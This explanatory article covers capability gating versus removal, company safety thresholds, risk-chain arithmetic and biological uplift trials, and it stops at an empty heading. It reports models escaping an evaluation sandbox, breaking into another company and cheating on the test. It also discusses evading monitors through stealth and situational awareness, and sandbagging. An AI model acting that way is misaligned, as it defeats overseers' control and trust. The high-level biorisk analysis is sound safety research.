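# Blocking dangerous combinations of AI capabilities

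## Harms that need several abilities at once

A single large AI model can explain chemistry, write software, plan a project and operate a computer. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable models have published policies on how they plan to keep these abilities from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control. In many accounts, such a catastrophe requires several abilities together. A developer can respond by removing one of the abilities from the model for everybody, or by leaving each of them available and blocking only the combination.

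Abilities are jointly necessary for a harm by a given route when the harm cannot happen by that route without every one of them. If a route requires A, B and C, someone who has A and B but no way of getting C cannot cause the harm that way, however good they are at A and B. They might still cause the same harm by another route that does not require C.

A chemical or biological attack is the usual example of misuse. The attacker broadly needs information about such weapons, a plan that puts the work in a feasible order, the practical skill to carry it out, and materials. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, described a novice with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money and no relevant expertise, who gets advice from an AI model as good as a human expert's. The model supplies the information and the planning, and perhaps makes up for some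 of the missing skill, but the novice still has to obtain the materials. Karnofsky concluded that the danger depends on society's precautions as well as on the model, and that effective enough restrictions on key materials and on technologies such as DNA synthesis could contain it.

Loss of control does not require a malicious user. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, includes a warning level that combines situational awareness with stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to find out and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model might be able to slip past a monitor using stealth alone, but it would need situational awareness to work out reliably which monitor was running, or when. If it lacked stealth, it could recognise the monitor and still get caught.

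### What each person already has

The model need not supply all the necessary abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the resources and expertise that someone can draw on to the rungs of a ladder. The harmful outcome becomes feasible at a certain height, which the guide calls a gate (unrelated to the combination gate described below). Hardly anyone starts at the bottom. A state, criminal organisation, laboratory or trained expert already has some rungs in place, such as money, staff, equipment and know-how. AI adds others, and the rest remain missing.

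That is why the risks of one model can vary greatly depending on who uses it. A model that was useful only for explaining why an experiment failed would not help a novice without a laboratory, but it could let a trained team that lacked only this advice finish its work. CSIS makes a similar contrast for nuclear weapons. A chatbot cannot supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium or a specialised plant, but it might lower the technical barriers for a state that already has the scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. Researchers use the word uplift for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with their other resources, usually the internet. It follows from the ladder that uplift depends on both the model and the user, so a figure measured on novices may be wrong for experts.

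If a harm requires five abilities, having four of them is not enough to cause it. Some of the necessary abilities are easy to get elsewhere, so withholding one of those from a model achieves little. CSIS therefore advises targeting safeguards at the particular barrier that AI is weakening.

### Removing an ability and gating a combination

Capability removal means taking an ability out of a model for every user, for example by excluding the relevant data from its training. A combination gate is a rule or mechanism that allows certain abilities separately but not together. With a gate, one user might get detailed help with laboratory technique and another might get sensitive information about disease, but nobody gets both.

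A gate withholds abilities, as removal does. Under a gate, a user who already has A and B does not get C, which for the dangerous route leaves this user in the same position as if the developer had removed C. Removal withholds C from everyone, once, before anyone uses the model, while a gate withholds it at the time of use and only from a person or an AI system that already has A and B.

Suppose a harm requires three abilities, A, B and C. There are eight possible selections of these abilities, from none to all three. Removing C leaves four: none, A, B, and A with B. A gate that blocks only the full set leaves seven. For *n* abilities, removing one leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ selections, or half of them, while the gate leaves 2ⁿ − 1, or all but one. The selections are not equally valuable, so removing C loses little in practice if hardly anyone has a harmless use for it.

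The gate's drawback is that its operator has to know which abilities the user already has, and the ladder shows how hard that can be. A trained specialist may have A and B from years of work and ask the model only for C. A gate that tracks only what the model has supplied will let that request through. Users can also get around a gate by recombination, which means combining abilities or outputs they obtained separately. Both removal and gates can be defeated by substitution, which means getting the missing ability from another model, a tool or a person.

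A developer can block a combination in three places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If the weights lack a necessary ability, the combination cannot form inside the model, whoever uses it. Training a model to refuse is a weaker measure because the ability remains. Google warns that people who obtain or modify the weights may be able to remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model or deployed around it.

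Developers can also set rules on who may use the model for what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes automated classifiers that guard against dangerous use related to chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions available to trusted users. Finally, developers can limit the permissions of an AI agent, which is a model that acts through tools. Permissions are what the agent may read, use or change, as distinct from what it is able to do. An agent that can read confidential files but has no channel to the outside cannot leak them through its own tools, however capable it is. Gates mostly belong in the rules and permissions, because all users of a model share the same weights.

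### Thresholds in company policies

Developers also have to decide when these measures become necessary, and they mainly use capability thresholds to do so. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a severe risk. Karnofsky wrote of if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes such frameworks as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation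 METR, found capability thresholds in nine of them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

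These thresholds mostly cover whole tasks that require a combination of capabilities, without listing the capabilities. Google says it traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its critical levels at the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess", which is close to the idea of joint necessity. However, the resulting threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is defined by uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at severe scale, with no set of capabilities listed.

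Anthropic also defines its chemical and biological thresholds by a task and a kind of actor. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that already exists in some form. The higher threshold concerns new weapons and a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. Without the model's help, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team has every rung of the ladder except that specialist's expertise, and the threshold depends on whether the model can supply it.

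Explicit combinations appear mainly where the concern is the AI system itself. Google, for example, pairs stealth with situational awareness. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, combines heavy reliance on the system, extensive access to sensitive assets, a moderate capacity for autonomous action and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Only the last two are abilities of the model. The organisation using the model decides how much to rely on it and how much access to give it, so it could stay below the threshold by giving the same model less access. Access is also a condition in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the company's first model at the Critical level, one that "with the right tools and access" can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems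 and work out how to attack them without human direction.

Some entries concern a single ability. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation alone. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards as separate research subjects, so a model that was moderately good at all four might not stand out under any of them. That list may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

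The main weakness of these thresholds is imprecision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they criticised thresholds that rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Precise thresholds are even harder to set for combinations of abilities. Google's loss-of-control level requires "enough" situational awareness and stealth, but it doesn't quantify either or specify how far strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. A threshold also determines only when safeguards are due, so the developer must still decide whether to remove an ability or gate the combination.

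### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky observed that in 2024 most of these were much easier than the dangerous task. For instance, a model might answer questions about weapons well but be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. Tests of the separate parts of a task are cheap and safe to repeat, but they can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is.

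Tests of a single ability can overstate the danger. CSIS contrasts two biological studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work themselves, and researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a task with several stages. Being able to write a protocol evidently doesn't guarantee being able to carry it out, although the second study used models from mid-2025 and its results may not hold for later ones. A damaging cyberattack also requires far more than a software flaw and a working way to exploit it, as Karnofsky noted. Even if someone can probably manage each step of a task, they may still be likely to fail at one of them if there are enough steps.

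Testing abilities separately can also understate the danger. A model may fail at something its user does well, so the failure offers no protection against that user. It may do badly in a bare test but much better with tools, more computing time or a skilled operator. It may also combine abilities in ways the testers did not plan for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A score on the assigned problems would not have shown any of this. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the episode is evidence of what they could do, but not of what an ordinary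 customer could have got from them.

Karnofsky proposed defining the hard test first. He uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest evaluation of a relevant capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use for key decisions. For the novice with an AI adviser, the evaluation would test whether the model can guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. A practical approximation would have participants use the model on laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work, with harmless substitutes, and compare their results with those of a control group that has no access to it. For cyber operations, specialists like those a moderately resourced state employs would use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting partners.

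Karnofsky wanted limit evals to serve as a backstop if abilities advanced quickly, and to guide the design of easy tests. A test of one component ability is useful when its designers can argue that nobody could pass the limit eval without passing it. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous capability, and a developer can use that result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A pass is much less informative. Karnofsky warned that as models improved, the easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or a clear sign of danger. They have since become less reassuring. By 2025, according to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting that frontier models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

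Even success in a limit eval does not prove that a model would raise the risk in the real world, because the test takes place under controlled conditions. Karnofsky suggested that once a model had passed the hardest test anyone could run, its developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability, and act on that assumption. If the amateurs in a limit eval do not finish the task, the result alone does not show whether they lacked information, planning or hands-on skill. A developer who wants to withhold a single ability has to know which one they lacked.

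## The arithmetic of necessary steps

Even if a developer finds out which missing ability held the amateurs back, it still has to estimate how much of the danger would disappear if the AI model stopped supplying that ability. Risk analysts often approach this with a risk chain, which divides an attack into steps that must all succeed and multiplies the probabilities of each step succeeding.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a risk chain to ask whether a biological attack would more likely come from amateurs, disgruntled researchers or governments. The actors in their model differ in power, which roughly means skill and resources. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, but the model still implies that a successful attack would probably come from a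 strong actor. As the number of steps falls, however, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor completes each step of an attack with probability 0.1 and a strong one with probability 0.9. If the attack has five steps and everyone tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for all the weak actors together and 0.59 for the strong one. If it has two steps, the expected numbers are 10 and 0.81. Each extra step divides the weak actors' expected successes by ten but reduces the strong actor's by only a tenth.

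An AI tool that made a step nearly certain to succeed would in effect remove it from the chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to ESM3, an AI model for biology, and concludes that access to it could make four of the seven steps in a standard chain easier. That count rests on subjective judgement, and a step that becomes only somewhat easier can still fail, so it remains part of the chain.

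### Which step matters most

For a chain of *n* steps, the probability of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula for both cyber and biological attacks. The product is exact as long as each probability really does take the earlier steps into account.

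A hypothetical attack has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of completing all four is 0.009, or slightly less than one in a hundred. The table shows how that chance changes when some steps get easier.

| Change | Chance of success | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 1 |
| First step rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.010 | 1.11 times |
| Last step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.045 | 5 times |
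| Last step rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.036 | 4 times |
| First three steps all rise to 1 | 0.100 | 11 times |
| Second, third and fourth steps all double | 0.072 | 8 times |

Perfect help with the first step raises the total by only about 11%, because most people could do it anyway. The same help with the last step, the bottleneck, multiplies the total by five. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), an early application of the risk chain to AI, makes the same point with rough ratings. It divides a biological attack into six steps. It rates the chance of success as high for the first three (forming the intent, planning and finding data), low for the fourth and fifth, which require laboratory work, and medium for the last. Help from AI therefore matters more in the second half of the chain.

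The total can never exceed the probability of the hardest step. Even if the first three steps became certain, the attack would succeed only one time in ten. Anterola and colleagues note that very large gains at the informational stages of a biological attack may therefore do little while the physical stages remain hard. But the relative increase can still be large. In the example, the total rises elevenfold even though the hardest step gets no easier.

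Small gains at every step can matter as much as a large gain at one. Anterola and colleagues cite a test of AI agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. An agent with a 95% success rate per step would complete all 32 steps 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them 72% of the time, although no single step was much of an obstacle at 95%.

The table also shows the effect of a substitute. Suppose a model would raise the last step to 0.5, and the total to 0.045, but its developer withholds that help. If attackers have no other source of help, the total stays at 0.009. If another model or a paid specialist raises the step to 0.4, the total is 0.036. Withholding the help then cuts the risk by only a fifth compared with giving it, and the risk is four times what it was before any such help existed. A developer who compared 0.045 with 0.009 would greatly overestimate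 the safeguard's effect.

### Routes around a necessary step

A step can be necessary for one route and irrelevant to another. Engineers represent this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of events that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes two basic connections, the AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the OR gate, whose output occurs if at least one does. The event at the top of the tree is usually a system failure in aerospace, but in a study of misuse it is the attacker's success.

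A minimal cut set is a smallest set of events that together cause the top event in a fault tree. If someone can cause a harm with abilities A, B and C, or with A and D, the minimal cut sets are {A, B, C} and {A, D}. C is necessary for the first route but not for the harm, so removing C leaves the second route open. A combination gate that blocks only A with B and C also leaves it open. Removing A closes both routes because A belongs to every minimal cut set. A gate can also close both, but it needs a second rule that blocks A with D.

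The chance that at least one of two independent routes works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are their probabilities of success. If the attacker in the four-step example has a second way of doing the last step, with a probability of 0.3, the step's overall probability becomes 0.37 and the total rises from 0.009 to about 0.033. Anterola and colleagues treat two of the six stages of a biological attack this way because each has several interchangeable routes, and they warn that assigning such a stage a single small probability understates the risk. In their cyber model, an attacker can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

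Some routes skip a step. *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* gives the example of dangerous information, which normally has to spread from the people who develop it to the people who use it. If the developers use it themselves, it doesn't need to spread, and a safeguard against its spread may be irrelevant.

### Skills that go together

Someone who does well at one difficult laboratory task will probably do well at the next. Multiplying average success rates ignores this, so it can greatly underestimate how many people complete every step. Suppose there are three steps, and half of all people pass each step with probability 0.9 while the other half pass with probability 0.1. The average rate at each step is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.125. But the skilled half completes all three steps 72.9% of the time and the unskilled half 0.1% of the time, so the true rate is 0.365,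 almost three times as high.

The chain formula gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on passing the earlier steps. Half of all people pass the first step. Nine out of ten of those are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second. An even larger share of those who pass the second are skilled, so 89% of them pass the third. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365.

Help at one step also changes who reaches the next. If an AI model ensured that everybody passed the first step, the average pass rate there would double from 0.5 to 1, but the overall pass rate would rise only to 0.41 rather than double, because most of the newcomers would be unskilled people who fail later. Evaluators therefore can't assume that uplift measured at one step will raise the overall pass rate by the same factor.

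The simplest remedy is to calculate the chain separately for each kind of person. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals and very small groups, separating people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, and everyone else. In one scenario, AI lowers two barriers at once by coaching people through laboratory work and helping them plan the operation. The number of people able to carry out the work rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

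The risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people hold no doctorate in the field, and Righetti assumed that they are less likely to attempt an attack. People who get through the laboratory stage without AI tend to be unusually able, which also helps them with the operation. With AI, less able people get that far, and Righetti assumed that this roughly cancels out the AI's help with planning.

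These figures depend heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% interval for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were slightly lower, rising from 0.1% a year to 0.6% a year.

### Repeated attempts

A small chance of success becomes substantial if enough people try. If each attempt has a 0.009 probability of success, 77 independent attempts make at least one success more likely than not. At 0.045, it takes only 16. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore combines the probability of success with the number of actors, how often they attack and the harm each success causes. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains that separating actors from attempts is useful because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack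 more often. A safeguard against novices would address only the increase in attackers.

Retrying a single step has the same effect as adding routes. In the four-step example, five independent tries at the last step, each with a 0.1 chance of success, raise that step's probability to 0.41 and the total probability to about 0.037. Someone who can easily repeat the bottleneck step is therefore much more dangerous than someone who gets only one attempt.

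Real attempts are rarely independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker whose first hundred deceptive emails fail. The attacker learns from those failures when writing the next one, so a calculation that gives every attempt the same odds underestimates the chance of eventual success. Assuming independence can also overestimate that chance. If one person from the half-skilled, half-unskilled population above tries the whole three-step chain three times, the formula for independent attempts gives a 0.74 chance of at least one success. The true figure is 0.49, because an unskilled person who fails once will probably keep failing.

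Attackers can also respond to the safeguards. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review of a 2006 US government assessment, found that event trees, which assign probabilities to successive events, were not enough on their own to model terrorism. In one of the volume's models, attackers observe the defences and react to them. Blocking one route may then push attempts towards another, and a fixed set of probabilities does not capture that shift.

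### Counting the lost benefits

The same kind of arithmetic applies to legitimate users. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 300 need ability A and 200 need ability B, including 10 who need both. If A and B together enable a serious harm, the developer could remove A, which would affect 300 users, or remove B, which would affect 200. Blocking only the combination would affect just the 10 who need both, and they would still have one of the two abilities.

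The gate has an advantage over removing B because few users need both abilities. If 150 people needed both, the gate would affect 150 users, not many fewer than the 200 who would lose out if the developer removed B. If everyone who needed B also needed A, gating the pair would affect as many users as removing B. If the gate also wrongly blocked one in twenty of the 480 users who need just one of the abilities, another 24 people would lose out, more than twice as many as the 10 it was meant to affect. The count also treats all users as equal, but those 10 might be doing unusually valuable work.

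The comparison assumes that nobody can obtain A and B separately and join them. Suppose an attacker who already has B finds a substitute for A outside the model with probability 0.2. If the developer removes A, the attacker's chance of getting it stays at 0.2. With a gate, the attacker can also try to get A from the same model through a second account or an accomplice. If that works with probability 0.5, independently of the search for a substitute, the attacker's overall chance of getting A is 0.6. Here the gate serves 290 more users than removing A does, but the attacker is three times as likely to succeed at this step. How often recombination works in practice depends on what the gate's operator can observe, which a later section covers.

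If another company's model also offers A, the 300 users lose less when the first developer removes it, but so does the attacker. Removing A therefore harms users most and gives the most protection when A is hard to find elsewhere.

### Many conditions or many routes

People who argue about AI catastrophes often disagree about whether disaster requires many things to all go wrong (a conjunctive account) or can happen through any of many different routes (a disjunctive account). Modest-looking assumptions can produce very different probabilities under the two accounts. If disaster requires six conditions, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. But if there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%.

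The conjunctive case is strongest when one step is both unavoidable and extremely hard. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that developing a new biological agent with global consequences includes such a step, tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. Montague also argues that AI would not help much with this step, because it requires real-world data that reasoning cannot replace. If Montague is right, poorly resourced attackers cannot produce such an agent however easy the other steps become. But the argument is theoretical, and no experiment has measured how much harder the step is. The argument also covers only new agents with very large effects, so it doesn't rule out smaller attacks.

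*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) supports the conjunctive side more cautiously. It found that specialised biological AI tools still underperformed at core tasks, and it called for studies of the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities. The tools have improved since. By 2026 Anterola and colleagues thought the physical and practical barriers still held but were weakening, as AI design tools and laboratory automation turn some of them into information problems. They call the reassurance that the weakest link provides a "monitored, time-limited assumption".

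The best argument for the disjunctive view is that a defender has to block every route, while an attacker needs only one and can choose the least defended. Lists of routes are also incomplete, and any route an analyst overlooks can only add to the risk. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2017 attempt by Barrett and Baum to map the major pathways to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Barrett and Baum used fault trees to identify combinations of events that could lead to such a catastrophe. They assigned no probabilities, so the trees can show that there are many routes but not that any of them is likely.

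People who make the conjunctive argument may mistakenly multiply probabilities as if the conditions were unrelated, when one fact, such as the existence of a very capable AI system, would make several of them likely at once. This mistake gave 0.125 instead of 0.365 above. People who make the disjunctive argument may count routes as independent when they share a step. Suppose all ten routes require the same ability, which an attacker obtains with probability 0.1, and each route then works half the time. Each route has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Treating the routes as independent would give about 40%.

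Neither description fits every harm, and most trees contain both kinds of gate. The most useful thing for a developer to look for is an ability that all the plausible routes share, because withholding it works even if there are as many routes as the disjunctive side claims. Finding one requires estimates of how hard each step is. For cyberattacks, analysts can draw on incident reports and simulated networks. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed how often a whole chain succeeds, so the probabilities are expert judgements that can't be checked against past attacks. Controlled trials on harmless tasks can at least measure how hard some of the steps are.

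## What biological uplift trials show about missing steps

Uplift trials are controlled trials that measure uplift. In biology, most have tested answers or written plans, because laboratory work is slow and expensive to study.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial in a physical laboratory is the 153-person study that CSIS contrasts with a protocol-writing test. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025. It recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

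Everyone in the trial could use the internet, including instructional videos. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice, which may be more help than the public could get from them.

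Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were an exercise in basic technique, three core tasks that together model a workflow with potential for misuse, and a measurement task. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a procedure, choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work without human help, but they could try as often as they liked. Assessors checked each sample against the standard without knowing which group it came from.

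Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI seemed to help more with single tasks. In the first core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who started.

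Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned, pooling the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. For the whole core sequence, their estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

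### Ahead at most steps but not at the end

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks, apart from the opening exercise, into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group led at every step except the last one of the second core task.

The 21 leads are not independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps. When the researchers treated progress through each task as a scale, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is decent evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than a score of 21 to 1 suggests.

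A group with an AI model can do better than a group without one at almost every step and still have no more people finish. Suppose 100 people have only the internet, and 40 of them reach the last step and 5 complete it. Another 100 people have an AI model, and 60 of them reach the last step, but again only 5 complete it.

A result like this has two likely explanations. The extra 20 people may be less able and fail at the hardest step, or the model's advice on the last step may be poor. The difference matters to a developer because a newer model may give better advice without its users' manual skills improving.

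The value of the help also depends on which step it comes at. AI appeared to help most with the first core task, which over half of the internet group could do anyway. As the chain model implies, making an easy step easier does little to raise overall success while nearly everyone still fails the later steps.

### What nine completions can show

The trial's designers had expected far more people to finish. So had the subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in a companion study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

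| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people in the AI group finished. About 31 would have finished if the designers' assumption had been right, and about 21 if the forecast had been. This is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices nearly that much under these conditions.

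The trial is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. With one more completion in the AI group, the two rates would have been practically equal, and with two more the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few completions would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes only that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

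The trial also left out parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them, so nobody had to carry out a whole project from beginning to end. The completion rates therefore don't measure how hard it is to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages together.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment can help a model diagnose the problem. More practice might have improved their results, but people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in the first core task.

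### Wrong advice before the hands-on work

The second core task, in which the AI group lost its lead, began with a two-part choice that participants could make entirely at a computer before the manual work started. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

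Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 reached the choice. In the original coding, 56 of them chose correctly, and 12 of those 56 completed the task. On those figures, almost four in five people who chose correctly then failed in the laboratory, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

The original coding counted too many people as having chosen correctly. Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and their notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. By that standard, 33 people got the first part of the choice right and 29 got both parts right. Only those 29 had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original coding.

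This means that part of the bottleneck was the advice people received rather than their manual skill. More than half of those who reached the choice had failed before their manual skill could make a difference. A language model should also be good at this kind of choice, because it required reasoning about written information and no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers at this stage.

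Better advice alone would not have transformed the result. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. Of the 12 who did complete it, a third also completed the other two core tasks. If the same share of the 25 had done so, about eight people would have finished the whole sequence, or 10% of the AI group. That is twice the actual number, but still far below the 27% that forecasters expected. Even eight may be too many, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the upper limit on the hands-on success rate.

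Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models were much worse at handling badly written questions. Both changes should matter most to novices, who may not know how to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. They therefore think that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This is still a prediction based on the models' better advice, and a new trial would have to show whether novices can turn that advice into laboratory results.

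Other trials of hands-on work have been small or short. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a single practical task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Some could use an AI reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. The people with AI did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Answers and plans

Novices gain much more from AI when they work entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had completed four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

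The absolute numbers are less dramatic. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, as *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out. (The multiplier of 4.16 is not simply one of these averages divided by the other.)

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. That gap may close as users become more practised or as models need less guidance. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

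The two studies used different models, people, tasks and measures of success, so the figures of 4.16 and 1.42 don't show that AI is three times as useful at a computer as in a laboratory. The direction of the difference is still plausible, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen, but still has to carry out a correct laboratory instruction by hand.

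Writing a whole plan falls between answering a question and doing the work. In July 2026 Amazon published the largest trial of planning so far, with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups. One wrote plans with an unreleased model, another used only the internet, and the third used the internet and then revised their plans with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

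Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, although specialists judged the instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers repeated the test and the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

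With such a strict standard, "no material uplift" can include a moderate benefit. The grades are also estimates, because nobody carried out the plans.

*Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, covers a much smaller trial. Novices had five hours to write a plan using only one AI model, either a pre-release version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The report found no significant difference between the models and concludes that neither gives novices material help. The comparison supports only a weaker conclusion, about whether Beam would add to the help people can already get from Kimi K3. It can't indicate how much more either model helps than the internet does.

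### What experts still lack

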